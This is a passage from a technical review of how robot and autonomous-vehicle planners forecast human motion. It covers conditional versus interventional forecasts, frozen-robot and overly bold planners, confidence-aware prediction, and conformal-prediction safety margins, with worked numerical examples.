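- A marginal forecast, P(ξ_H | φ), ignores the robot's plan. The driver slowed down in 80% of the 10% of recordings where a car moved in, so the forecast is 8%.
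- A conditional forecast, P(ξ_H | ξ_R, φ), treats the plan as an observed fact. It looks only at recordings in which a car moved in, so the forecast is 80%.
- An interventional forecast, P(ξ_H | do(ξ_R), φ), treats the plan as an action that the robot imposes. The "do" is notation from the theory of causality. Here the forecast is also 80%.

The marginal forecast comes out so low because it averages over whatever the recorded cars did:

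P(ξ_H | φ) = Σ P(ξ_H | ξ_R, φ) · P(ξ_R | φ)

where the sum runs over the possible trajectories of the car in the robot's place. Rhinehart and colleagues point out that such a forecast discards something the planner knows, namely its own plan, and falls back on the mix of behaviour in the training data. So it doesn't describe drivers who ignore the car. It describes their reactions to an average car, which in this case mostly waited.

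If a failed merge costs 20 and waiting costs 8, the planner predicts that moving in will cost about 18 (0.92 × 20), so it waits. The actual average cost of moving in would be 4 (0.2 × 20). This error is hard to notice because it is the opposite of overconfidence.

Conditional forecasts go wrong in a different kind of scene. Two cars approach a junction, and 60% of drivers yield there whatever the other car does. Human drivers in the robot's place watch first, then go 90% of the time when the other driver yields and 10% of the time when the other driver doesn't. In 100 recorded encounters, the watching driver goes 54 times in front of someone who yields and 4 times in front of someone who doesn't. The other driver therefore yielded in 54 of the 58 encounters in which the watching driver went, or 93%. A robot that goes without watching will meet a yielding driver only 60% of the time.

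| | Marginal | Conditional | Interventional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that the driver behind slows if the car moves in | 8% | 80% | 80% |
| Chance that the driver at the junction yields if the car goes | 60% | 93% | 60% |

With a crash cost of 100 and a waiting cost of 10, a planner that uses the conditional forecast at the junction predicts a cost of about 7 for going. The planner therefore goes, but the actual average cost of going is 40. Only the interventional forecast is right in both rows, but it can't be obtained simply by counting cases in recordings.

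### The frozen robot

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) described how a robot can be too timid in a crowd. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner rates every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. Trautman and Krause called this the freezing robot problem, though many later papers say "frozen". *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) notes that a way through usually exists.

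Trautman and Krause concluded that neither the individual predictions nor their uncertainty had much to do with robots freezing in crowds. This suggests that sharper forecasts would not solve the problem, although uncertainty seems a natural explanation for it. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) describes how cautious predictions for many people can add up until they cover every possible route.

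Suppose a robot 60 centimetres wide meets a row of people walking towards it with gaps of 50 centimetres between them. Even a perfectly accurate forecast of the paths they would take on an empty pavement would show no gap wide enough for the robot. But if the robot kept moving forward, two of them would each shift ten centimetres and it would fit through. The forecast leaves out this gap because people would make it only in response to the robot.

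It is probably too strong to say, as a general rule, that freezing has little to do with how wide the predictions are. The worst-case planner behind the cyclist freezes because its predictions are too wide, and narrower ones would let it move. In a dense crowd, though, leaving cooperation out of the model seems to matter more. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013) extended the original model to people with several possible goals and completed 488 runs with a robot in dense crowds to test whether cooperation improves navigation. Their later work concluded that a robot needs a model of cooperation to be both safe and efficient in such crowds.

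### Choosing the other person's move as well

Trautman and Krause addressed this by forecasting the robot and the crowd together. *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2017) explains that the planner finds the most probable joint trajectory for everyone, and the robot follows its own part until the next observation. The forecast can include people making room for the robot, so the robot no longer freezes.

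The trouble starts when the planner also looks for a joint trajectory that suits the robot. In terms of cost, it then solves

min over ξ_R and ξ_H of c(ξ_R, ξ_H) − log P(ξ_R, ξ_H | φ)

The planner now also minimises over the human's trajectory ξ_H, so it chooses the other driver's move along with the robot's. The logarithm penalises improbable moves, but only slightly.

In the earlier left-turn example, waiting costs 5, a collision costs 100, and the oncoming car yields with probability p. For simplicity, the example assumes that the robot's moves are equally likely and independent of the other driver's. The pair "robot goes, other car yields" scores 0 − log p, and the pair "robot waits, other car keeps coming" scores 5 − log(1 − p). The first score is lower whenever p is above about 0.7%, so this planner turns in front of the oncoming car even if only one driver in ten yields, when the expected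 cost of going is 90. A heavier weight on the logarithm would raise the threshold, but the collision cost would still have no effect, because the planner never chooses the pair of moves in which the cars collide.

### Timid, bold and contingent plans in simulated traffic

Rhinehart and colleagues compared these errors directly in CARLA, a driving simulator. They built three scenes, each with one other car. In the first, the robot turns left across an oncoming car. In the second, it overtakes a car that may speed up to prevent it. In the third, it turns right at a stop sign into a lane with a car already in it. Each time, the robot first decides whether to begin, by entering the junction or the opposite lane. The other car then either makes room or doesn't, and the robot decides whether to finish.

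The researchers chose four locations per scene, trained on one, and tested every planner ten times at each of the other three, for 30 runs per scene. They counted how often the robot reached its goal, and how often it did so without a near-collision and as fast as an expert would. The table gives both counts, in that order.

| Planner | Left turn | Overtaking | Right turn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
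| Model of the robot's own driving only | 30, 16 | 10, 8 | 15, 2 |
| Fixed plan under uncertain humans | 30, 0 | 30, 0 | 30, 0 |
| Joint plan for robot and human | 30, 9 | 29, 12 | 23, 9 |
| Planner built on MFP, an earlier forecaster | 30, 9 | 16, 9 | 9, 9 |
| Contingency plan | 29, 28 | 27, 27 | 27, 27 |

With the fixed plan, the robot always reached its goal, but never quickly. In the left turn, it always waited for the oncoming car to clear the junction, even in runs where that car would have yielded. A poor forecast can't explain this, because Rhinehart and colleagues designed the baseline to show the best such a planner could do with a perfect model. They built it from the paths their scripted expert could take at each step and left out the learned model of likely behaviour. However, its objective penalises breaking a constraint very heavily, which makes it closer to a worst-case planner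 than to one that minimises a moderate expected cost.

The joint plan had a near-collision every time the other car failed to yield. It reached the goal in 82 of 90 runs and the contingency plan in 83, but only 30 of the joint plan's runs were quick and clean, compared with 82 of the contingency plan's. The fixed plan reached the goal in every run, so it would be the best choice if only eventual arrival mattered.

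It is uncertain how far these numbers carry over to real roads. The "human" cars followed hand-written scripts, and the training data came from the same scripts, so the model could learn the same reactions it would later be tested on. Each scene also had only one other car. The experiment does show that the fixed plan is timid and the joint plan is bold because of how the planner treats the other driver, since both behaviours appear even when the situation is simple and the other driver's options are known.

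### Why recordings flatter a conditional forecast

The obvious solution seems to be a forecaster that takes the robot's plan as an input. Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, built one at Waymo from recordings equivalent to 18 years of continuous driving. In training, they gave the model the recorded future of one vehicle in each scene as an extra input, but withheld it in 5% of examples so that the same model could also make marginal forecasts.

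Knowing one car's future reduced the probability-weighted average error in the predicted trajectories of the other cars by about 10%, from 3.49 to 3.14 metres. The error of the best of the six most likely trajectories fell by only 3%, which suggests that the extra input mainly improved the probabilities assigned to the trajectories, rather than the trajectories themselves.

Lower error on recordings is poor evidence that the forecaster has learned how people react, though. At the junction where 60% of drivers yield, a marginal forecaster that always predicts yielding is right 60% of the time. A conditional forecaster that predicts yielding when the recorded car goes and not yielding when it waits is right 90% of the time. But the other driver in that example doesn't respond to the car at all. The conditional forecaster is more accurate because the car responds to the other driver, so the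 car's trajectory reflects what its own driver saw.

Tolstaya and colleagues also derive a score for how strongly two vehicles interact, based on how much the forecast for one changes when the model is given the other's future. The score is the same in both directions, so it can't show which driver influenced which. That would matter for planning, but not for the score's main use, which is finding interesting scenes in a large archive.

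Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022) make this objection in *Interventional Behavior Prediction* and illustrate it with a simulation. A human-driven car and a robot car are each 15 metres from the point where their paths cross. The human is travelling at 8 metres per second and the robot at 5, so the human would normally pass first. Instead, the robot accelerates hard, at 5 metres per second squared, up to 10 metres per second. The researchers computed the conditional forecast for this plan from the behaviour of two ordinary drivers, then simulated what happens when the robot carries out the plan, with 10,000 trials for each.

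In the conditional forecast, the human always yields and the cars never collide. When the manoeuvre was actually simulated, the human sometimes didn't yield, and when he did, he began to brake much later than forecast. An ordinary driver in the robot's position would rarely accelerate like that unless the other car was already slowing down, so conditioning on the acceleration selects the cases in which the human was going to yield anyway. Tang and colleagues compare this conditioning to assuming that the human knows the robot's plan in advance.

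### Hiding the robot's later moves

Their remedy is to make the forecast of the person's position at any moment depend only on the robot's motion up to that moment, because a person can react to what the robot has already done but not to what it will do later. At the junction, this rule gives the right answer of 60%, because the other driver decides before the car goes.

Trajectron++, the forecaster that Kedia and colleagues also started from, breaks the rule when it receives the robot's plan. The plan enters the network in three places. At the first, it enters step by step as the forecast unfolds, which is harmless. The second is active only during training. The third summarises the whole plan and uses the summary to set the probabilities of the person's broad choices, so the last second of the robot's plan can affect the forecast for the person's first second. Tang and colleagues blocked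 only this third input.

To test the change without putting a robot on the road, they split the robot's six-second future into three parts and used Shapley values to measure how much each part improved the forecast for the first two seconds. Shapley values, a method from game theory, assign credit to each part by adding it to every possible combination of the others and averaging the gain. The second and third parts should get no credit, because they come after the two seconds being forecast.

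| Robot's motion | Gain with the original network (m) | Gain with the input blocked (m) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First two seconds | 0.0148 | 0.0053 |
| Middle two seconds | 0.0049 | 0.0000 |
| Last two seconds | 0.0044 | 0.0000 |

These are average gains in displacement error on nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings. In the original network, almost 40% of the total gain came from the robot's future actions. The gains are tiny and varied greatly between scenes. Tang and colleagues expect the bias to appear only in highly interactive situations, which make up a small share of ordinary driving.

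The usual scores would not have revealed the problem. Compared with a network that got no plan, both versions lowered the average error of the best of six trajectories by 7%. Likelihood improved by 13% with the original but only 5% with the blocked version, so someone choosing by likelihood would pick the original, which has the fault. Tang and colleagues therefore suggest that a benchmark first reject any forecaster whose score benefits noticeably from the robot's later motion, and compare accuracy only among the rest.

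However, respecting the order of events isn't enough to make a forecast interventional. Suppose another driver waves the recorded driver through, and the recorded driver sees the wave but the sensors don't detect it. The recorded car sets off, and the other car slows down a moment later. Because the recorded car moved first, a forecaster that uses only past events would still learn that setting off makes people yield. Fixing this requires including the wave in the context, but a development team can never be sure it has included everything that drivers notice.

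An accurate forecast doesn't guarantee a good plan. At the junction, a planner given the true figure of 60% but limited to one fixed plan will wait, at a cost of 10. A contingency plan that edges forward first, at a cost of 1, would have an average cost of 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.

### When the robot drives unlike the people it learned from

Tang and colleagues call the time-order rule only a basic requirement. A planner can query the forecaster with any plan, but the forecaster was trained only on plans that people carried out. Few drivers in a recording accelerate into a closing gap, so the forecast for that manoeuvre is largely guesswork. Tang and colleagues recommend a separate detector that flags plans unlike anything in the training data.

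The errors can also build on each other. Swamy and colleagues cite a known result that a model with an error rate of ε on its test data can have errors of order εT² when it runs forward for T steps. The reasoning is roughly as follows. At each step there is a chance ε of a first mistake, and a mistake may take the model into a situation it has never seen, where it could be wrong for all the remaining steps. A mistake at step t then spoils T − t + 1 steps, and the expected number of wrong steps is at most

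ε · (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε · T(T + 1)/2

With an error rate of 1% and 20 steps, the formula gives an upper limit of 2.1 wrong steps, compared with 0.2 if each error stayed isolated. Doubling the horizon to 40 steps raises the limit to 8.2. A model that recovers quickly from its mistakes will stay far below this limit, but low error on recorded driving does not guarantee low error on the states that the robot's own plans lead to.

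Swamy and colleagues used the simulated merge described earlier to test whether more data solves this. In that merge, the robot does best by moving in front of the other driver, who will make room. The researchers trained the neural network on three kinds of data.

| Data | How they collected it | Result with more data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Off-policy | The robot drives at constant speed near the other car | No improvement; the robot still merges behind |
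| On-policy | The robot drives with its current model, retrains on the result and repeats | No improvement |
| Idealised | On-policy data mixed with drives by a robot that plans with the true model of the driver | Matches the goal-based model, with about ten times as much data |

The failure of the on-policy data is surprising because collecting data from the robot's own driving is the standard remedy for this kind of shift. The network's initial predictions did not account for the robot's influence on the other driver, so the robot let her pass. The new data then contained only drivers whom the robot had let pass. The network fitted these data well, so retraining did not correct it. The same could happen to a car company that retrains on logs from cars that tend to yield, with each update reinforcing the prediction that other drivers won't make room.

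With the goal-based model, the robot merged in front from the start, even though the two models' initial forecasts were nearly identical. The models differed in how their forecasts changed when the robot's plan changed. The network's forecast hardly changed, because none of its training examples showed a reaction. The goal-based model predicted that if the robot moved over, the driver would slow down to avoid a collision and so make room. Two models can therefore score the same on recordings and lead to opposite plans.

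A third approach had the robot learn by trial and error, without a model of the driver. It used several orders of magnitude more data and still performed far worse than the other two. When Swamy and colleagues tested the trained models on drivers who behaved differently than those in training, the goal-based model generally performed better.

The researchers attach several warnings to these results. At first, the simulated driver matched the goal-based model's assumptions exactly. One of those assumptions, that the human knows the robot's future plan, would require mind-reading, and Tang and colleagues object to the same assumption in conditional forecasts. The researchers also designed the merge specifically so that the robot's influence on the other driver would matter. In an earlier version, where the robot came up from behind to make the other driver move aside, most wrong forecasts still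 led to the right plan. They also think that the network could do well with better exploration, or with enough recordings of people merging among people. The study is good evidence that more data of the wrong kind may not help, but it says little about which kind of model to use on a real road.

### Driving the way others expect

If forecasts fail when the robot behaves unlike the people in the recordings, one answer is to make it behave more like them. Chiva Gil, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability Awareness For Efficient and Robust Multi-Agent Coordination*, have the robot run the forecaster on itself, as a stand-in for what other road users expect of it. The planner then adds a penalty to its usual cost at each step k:

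γ^k · λ · KL(q_k ‖ p_k)

Here q_k is a narrow bell curve around the robot's planned position, p_k is the forecaster's distribution for the robot, and λ sets how much surprise matters. The discount γ, which is below 1, reduces the penalty at later steps because expectations will have changed by then. If both distributions are round and equally wide, the divergence is the squared distance between plan and expectation divided by twice the variance, so the penalty is small for slight departures and grows quickly for larger ones.

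This should also make conditional forecasts less misleading. The 93% figure at the junction is correct for a car that watches and then goes as selectively as the recorded drivers did, but not for a robot that goes regardless. The difference between the two forecasts shrinks as the robot's behaviour gets closer to that of the recorded drivers.

In simulations where every car used the method and the same forecaster, there were no deadlocks in 30 runs at a T-junction or 30 runs at a lane merge. The shared forecaster worked as a convention about which car goes first. Without the penalty, 30% of runs at the T-junction and 73% at the lane merge ended in deadlock, with each car waiting for the other.

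The researchers then tried one robot among recorded human drivers, in four scenes from Waymo's public motion dataset.

| Scene | Collisions, no penalty | Collisions, λ = 75 | Collisions, λ = 120 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First crossing | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| Second crossing | 87% | 0% | 23% |
| Intersection | 27% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 53% | 0% | 0% |

This result is weaker than it looks. The other cars replayed their recorded motion and couldn't react, so the test can't measure whether real drivers find a predictable robot easier to deal with. The human driver whose place the robot took presumably got through each scene without a crash, and the forecaster was trained to imitate such drivers. Any method that pulls the robot towards that driver's path will therefore avoid most collisions with the replayed cars. A planner with collision rates of 27% to 87% is also easy to improve on.

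Making the robot more predictable can also limit its progress. In the first crossing, the distance travelled fell from 75 metres without the penalty to 68 and then 56 as the penalty grew. In the second, it fell from 76 to 55 and then 38. In a simpler experiment, an observer at first believed that the robot was probably heading for a goal other than its own. With a large enough penalty, the robot kept doing what the observer expected and never reached its own goal.

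### A separate forecast for each plan

Two papers from 2026 return to forecasts that depend on the robot's plan, and both build them step by step. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* uses SMART, a generative model that repeatedly chooses the next short piece of motion for every road user, much as a language model produces text. The planner draws many candidate plans for the robot. For each plan, it feeds the robot's motion into SMART step by step and samples several possible responses from the other road users.

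The paper warns that such planners tend to become aggressive, because the robot acts and everyone else has to adapt. Sampling several responses to each plan is meant to counter this, since some simulated drivers won't yield, which raises the plan's cost. Sampling can also favour plans that make the other drivers' intentions clearer. In simulation, the paper reports better safety and efficiency than with a planner that forecasts before it plans. To save time, however, the method allows only the most likely pieces of motion at each step, which could remove the rare driver who doesn't yield.

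The other difficulty is computation, since 2,000 candidate plans with 20 responses to each would require the model to generate 40,000 futures every cycle. *INTERACT* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by assuming that people react to a car's apparent intention and not to its exact path. The planner picks a small set of distinct intentions, such as an early or a late lane change at various speeds, and gets one forecast for each. It then adjusts each plan using that plan's forecast, and penalises departures from the original trajectory so that the forecast reaction should still apply.

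They also use SMART, and replace the robot's motion at every step with the planned motion. They call this exact conditioning, but it is an intervention by Tang and colleagues' definition, because the model predicts each step of the other cars' motion using the robot's past motion but not its future motion. An intervention is better than conditioning for a planner.

Distelzweig and colleagues report that, on the nuPlan benchmark, the strongest planners that considered other road users still used constant-velocity forecasts, and that planners with reactive forecasts had not driven better. They also report that *INTERACT* sets a new best result on both nuPlan and interPlan, with the largest gains in interactive scenes. This would be a real change if others can reproduce it, but the result comes from simulated traffic and one research group. The assumption about intentions also needs checking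 in situations where people communicate through small movements. Moving half a metre into a lane and moving a metre and a half into it may reflect the same intention, but the driver behind could well react differently to each.

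## Adjusting trust in the forecast while the robot runs

A robot can check its forecast within a fraction of a second by observing where the person went. An ordinary nominal planner uses this observation only as the starting point for the next forecast, but the robot can also use it to judge how reliable the forecaster is. If a pedestrian keeps doing things that the forecaster gave a low probability, the next forecast for her probably deserves less trust, and the robot should give her more room.

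### One number for how well the model fits

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues built this into a small quadcopter that flies around a walking person, in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*. Their forecaster assumes that the person wants to reach a known place by a short route. It gives each possible step u from her position x a value Q(x, u), which is minus the length of the step, minus the distance then left to the goal. The probability of a step is

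P(u | x, β) = exp(β · Q(x, u)) / Σ exp(β · Q(x, u′))

where the sum runs over all the steps u′ she could take. The parameter β sets how closely she follows the model. At β = 0 every step is equally likely, and as β grows, the probability concentrates on steps that lead straight to the goal.

Suppose the goal is ten metres ahead and each step is one metre long. A sideways step makes the walk about 1.05 metres longer than a forward step does. At β = 10, the sideways step is about 36,000 times less likely than a forward step. At β = 0.05, it is only 5% less likely.

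Researchers usually call β the rationality coefficient, because a low value describes someone who acts almost at random. Fisac and colleagues instead treat it as a measure of how well the model describes the person. Someone who walks around a coffee spill is behaving sensibly, but she looks irrational under a model that omits the spill. The robot can detect that its model no longer describes her without identifying why she left the direct route.

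The robot keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β. After every observed step, it updates them by Bayes' rule, multiplying each by the probability of that step under that value of β and then rescaling them to add up to 1. Suppose there are only two values, one for a confident model and one for a loose model, and the robot considers both equally plausible. If the person takes a step that has probability 0.02 under the confident model and 0.20 under the loose one, the probability of the loose model rises from 0.5 to about 0.91.

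| | Confident model | Loose model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the step | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probability of the step | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Product | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| After the step | 9% | 91% |

A second step of the same kind would leave the confident model with 1%.

The new forecast is a mixture of the two models' forecasts, weighted by these probabilities. As the loose model gains weight, the forecast spreads over more of the room, and routes that looked safe no longer do. Suppose a route has a 0.1% chance of collision under the confident model and 5% under the loose one, and the quadcopter rejects anything above 1%, the limit used in the study. With 95% of the weight on the confident model, the mixture gives about 0.35%, so the quadcopter keeps its route. With only 9% on the confident model, the mixture gives about 4.6%, so the quadcopter needs another route. It has to switch once the loose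 model's weight passes about 18%.

Trust can also recover. If an ordinary step has probability 0.80 under the confident model and 0.20 under the loose one, it multiplies the odds in favour of the confident model by four. After the two surprising steps, it takes four ordinary ones to make the confident model the more probable of the two again.

The robot also has to give old evidence less weight. Starting from equal odds, ten ordinary steps would otherwise put the odds at about a million to one, and it would then take seven surprising steps to overturn them. Fisac and colleagues therefore move the probabilities slightly towards equality between observations. If each move covers 5% of the distance to equality, two surprising steps are enough.

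### Around the coffee spill

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three set-ups. In the first, people walked straight to a goal that was in the robot's model. In the second, they had to avoid a spill that was missing from the model. In the third, they walked in a triangle, first to two goals in the model and then to one that was missing from it. The researchers then simulated a quadcopter flying across the room during each recorded walk, with β fixed at 10, fixed at 0.05, or inferred from the person's steps.

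When the model was complete, all three versions did about equally well. At the spill, the quadcopter that inferred β almost always kept a safe distance and reached its goal sooner than both fixed versions, which came closer to the person. With the unknown goal, the three kept similar distances, but the version that inferred β was several seconds faster.

The quadcopter with β fixed at 0.05 came closer at the spill, which is odd, since a robot that trusts its forecasts less should be more careful. One possible reason is that the forecast treats the person's steps as almost random, so it spreads widely around where she started but doesn't move forward with her as she walks. If so, a very low β isn't a safe default.

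The recorded people couldn't respond to a simulated quadcopter, and there was only one person in the room at a time. The planner also limited the quadcopter to 0.25 metres per second, a quarter of walking speed. The team also flew a real quadcopter near a person, but the comparison comes from the simulations. Updating β takes little computation because ten values are enough. Forecasting takes more because the robot has to spread probability over every position the person could reach, one time step after another.

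### What the safety guarantee assumes

The guarantee combines a forecast of the person with a worst-case limit on how far the quadcopter can stray from its planned path, which depends on its physics and on disturbances such as wind. The forecast holds only if some value of β describes the person's behaviour well. It also assumes that she doesn't react to the robot, which is cautious for people who step out of the way but not for a child who runs over to look.

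The planner also approximates the chance of a collision along a whole route by using the highest chance at any single moment, because the exact figure is too slow to compute. If a route has three risky moments at 0.8% each, the planner counts 0.8% and accepts the route. The true figure could be as high as 2.4%, if the three collisions would happen in different cases. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this approximation is optimistic, but argue that constant replanning makes up for it. In the journal version, *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* (2020), Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues claim more carefully that the routes avoid collisions with the chosen probability "to a good approximation".

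The robot can detect a bad model from a low β only if the model can't explain what the person is doing. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, applied the same idea to a robot arm that learns what people want when they demonstrate a task or push the arm. They warn that a wrong model can still explain a person's first few inputs fairly well, so the robot mistakes the model's error for slight noise in those inputs. The problem gets worse as the model gets richer. If a pedestrian model has one possible goal, the robot will quickly detect that someone is heading elsewhere. If it has twenty, one of them probably lies in roughly her direction, so the robot needs to watch her for longer before none of them fits.

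### A margin from past errors

Conformal prediction measures a forecaster's errors on recordings it wasn't trained on and uses those errors to set a safety margin. It works with any forecaster and doesn't need a model of how people choose their steps.

Suppose an engineer has 19 such recordings and measures the error of each forecast two seconds ahead. The four largest errors are 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.6 metres. For a margin that holds 90% of the time, the engineer takes the 18th smallest error, 0.9 metres. If the next person comes from the same population as the recorded ones, her error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 20th among the 20 errors. It exceeds 0.9 metres only if it ranks 19th or 20th, which has a 2 in 20 chance, or 10%.

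In general, with K recordings and an acceptable failure probability δ, the margin is the p-th smallest error, where

p = (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up

For 95%, the engineer would have to use the largest error, 1.6 metres. For 99%, p would be 20, but there are only 19 errors, so no finite margin is large enough. The engineer would need at least 99 recordings to get a finite margin for 99%.

In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) use these margins in a receding-horizon planner. If the robot must stay half a metre from people and the margin is 0.9 metres, it stays at least 1.4 metres from each predicted position. To cover a whole trip of T steps, they divide the acceptable failure probability by T, because the chance of failing at least once is at most the sum of the chances at each step. For a 95% guarantee over 20 steps,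 each step may fail only 0.25% of the time. Meeting that limit requires at least 399 recordings. With their 2,000 calibration recordings, the margin at each step is the fifth-largest error.

The sum is a cautious bound, so the method exceeded its guarantee in tests. In a simulated scene with three pedestrians, all the forecasts made at the start stayed within their margins in 498 of 500 test cases, and the guarantee required only 475. Replanning recovered some of the efficiency, reducing the average cost to 367 from 414 for a single plan made at the start. In the CARLA driving simulator, a car crossed a junction with four pedestrians 100 times and broke the distance limit once, while the guarantee allows five violations.

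The CARLA test departs from the theory in several ways, though. The runs lasted 60 steps, but the researchers calculated the margins for only 30 because they had too few recordings for 60. They also used the smallest margin they had found for each look-ahead time, and let the planner break the distance limit, with a penalty, when it had no other option. The result is encouraging, but the proof doesn't strictly cover it. The proof also assumes that the planner can find an acceptable plan at every step, but in a crowd, wide margins can rule out every plan.

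Conformal prediction adds very little computation while the robot moves, since the sorting happens beforehand. In the CARLA simulator, the forecaster and planner ran twice a second. The main drawback is that the robot progresses more slowly, because wider margins mean longer detours.

The stated probability is an average over everyone the robot meets. If 4% of pedestrians are running and the rest are walking, a 95% margin could fail for every runner and still hold for 95% of pedestrians overall. The margin also has the same width on all sides, so, like displacement error, it doesn't separate harmless errors from dangerous ones. A 95% margin also may not cover a swerve that happens once in 1,000 passes.

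A fixed margin doesn't respond to the person in front of the robot. Adaptive conformal prediction does, by changing the failure probability it aims for after each forecast. The usual rule is

new δ = old δ + γ · (target − miss)

where miss is 1 if the person left the margin and 0 if she didn't, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With a target of 5%, one miss lowers δ as much as 19 successes raise it, so the margin widens abruptly and shrinks slowly. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses such margins to build shields, which block unsafe actions, while the robot is planning. This version of the method guarantees only the long-run share of misses. They may all fall in the same few seconds, with the same pedestrian.

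### When the margin changes the people

The guarantee holds only if the people the robot meets behave like those in the calibration recordings. Lindemann and colleagues explicitly assume that the robot's actions don't change how people move. They consider this roughly true of a car that drives conservatively, but acknowledge that it can fail when a robot gets too close to a pedestrian.

The assumption is hard to satisfy because the margin affects how the robot drives, which in turn affects how people react. Suppose a car drives slowly while engineers record the pedestrians around it. The pedestrians cross predictably, so the forecast errors are small and the margin is narrow. The narrow margin lets the car drive faster and closer to pedestrians, and some of them hurry or jump back. The errors grow, and the margin is now too small. If the engineers calibrate again, the margin widens, the car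 slows down, and the new recordings no longer describe how pedestrians behave around it.

One response is to widen the margin enough to cover any population close to the recorded one. Lindemann and colleagues suggested this in 2022, and *When Environments Shift* (2026) develops robust margins for changes in traffic density, visibility, social norms and the way road users influence one another. Someone still has to specify in advance how large the change could be, which is difficult.

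Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, a team that includes Lindemann, call the circle a chicken-and-egg problem. They get out of it in small steps:

1. Start with a margin so wide that it is safe however the car drives, and make a plan with it.
2. Carry out this plan many times and compute the margin that people's behaviour actually required.
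3. Add the furthest that people's paths could shift because of the next change of plan, and make a new plan with the total.
4. Repeat from the second step.

For example, suppose the margin calculated from the recordings is 0.8 metres. The next plan changes the car's acceleration by at most 0.2 metres per second squared at any moment, and each change of 1 metre per second squared can move a pedestrian's path by at most 1.5 metres. Her path can therefore shift by at most 0.3 metres, so the car uses a margin of 1.1 metres.

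This restores the guarantee for every round, but it needs a lot of data. To be 95% confident of a margin that holds 95% of the time, their formula requires at least 600 runs of each plan. They tested the method on a car with a pedestrian and on a quadcopter.

The third step also relies on a doubtful assumption, that a small change in driving causes at most a proportionally small change in walking. If the car approaches a little more slowly, a person waiting at the kerb may decide to cross, which moves her path by several metres. An engineer could choose a constant of proportionality large enough to cover this, but the margins would then be close to those of a worst-case planner.

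Binny (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, also recalibrates repeatedly and gives conditions under which the process settles down. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares several such methods and points out that this kind of result differs from a guarantee for each round. A method that guarantees only that the margins will eventually settle doesn't protect the people the robot meets before then. The 2026 paper adds a margin for each update, as Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues do, and extends this to several robots that share a mission.

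These replies replace the assumption that people ignore the robot with a limit on how strongly they react to it. That is an improvement, but the limit has to come from measurements of real people. Without those measurements, the stated probability is no more reliable than a guess. A developer can still use conformal prediction to choose a sensible margin, then check the robot's logs to see whether people move outside that margin as rarely as the stated probability implies.

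### Replaying people seen before

A robot can also use stored trajectories of real people as its forecasts instead of a forecasting model. In *Probabilistic Motion Planning and Prediction via Partitioned Scenario Replay*, De Groot, Sridharan and colleagues (2024) sort recorded walks into groups by how the person had just been moving. When the robot meets someone, it finds the group that matches the person's last few velocities and plans a route that avoids every trajectory it replays from that group.

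The guarantee comes from the number of stored walks. If a route avoids many independent examples of what people did in this situation, it will probably avoid the next person too. The groups become narrower with more data, so the robot makes smaller detours. With very little data, all the walks fall into one group, and the robot has to avoid every stored walk.

Looking up the trajectories for eight people, with 528 trajectories each, took 0.94 milliseconds, whereas De Groot and colleagues report that Trajectron++ takes roughly 100 milliseconds to fit its distribution. But the forecasts are less accurate, with an average displacement error of 0.33 metres on the ETH-UCY pedestrian recordings, compared with 0.19 metres for the unrestricted Trajectron++.

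In a 45-minute trial, a wheeled robot started with no data and drove back and forth among pedestrians. It learned to distinguish slow walking, fast walking and setting off from a standstill, and De Groot and colleagues report that it navigated successfully. The safety guarantee in this trial was much weaker than the phrase suggests. It limited the collision risk of each three-second plan only to 25%, with 99% confidence, based on 101 replayed walks. The actual risk was presumably far lower, since the robot replanned many times a second and the bound is loose. A tighter bound needs more walks in every group.

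The proof also assumes that the stored walks are independent. The researchers saved only one every ten steps for this reason, but pieces of the same person's walk still have a lot in common. If the robot starts to drive differently, the stored walks will still reflect how people reacted to its old behaviour.

### Working out whether someone is paying attention

A pedestrian who has seen the robot will usually help to avoid a collision, but one looking at her phone won't. In *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans*, Amiri and Hosseinzadeh (2025) have the robot infer whether a person is "unconcerned", meaning that the person either hasn't noticed the robot or isn't willing to make way for it.

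The robot predicts two plans for the person. In the attentive plan, she heads for her goal and tries to keep away from the robot. In the inattentive plan, she only heads for her goal. In the paper's settings, she has 25 possible actions, and the robot assumes that she follows her plan half the time and picks an action at random otherwise. The planned action therefore has a probability of 0.5 + 0.5/25 = 0.52, and every other action has a probability of 0.02. If the two plans predict different actions and she takes the one from the inattentive plan, the odds that she is inattentive rise by a factor of 26. From equal odds, one such step raises the probability that she is inattentive to 96%.

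The robot makes this judgment very quickly, perhaps too quickly. An attentive person could look inattentive after one step if her goal differs from the one the robot assumes. The robot would then give her more room than she needs. This is safer than the opposite mistake of judging an inattentive person attentive because she happened to swerve away from the robot for her own reasons.

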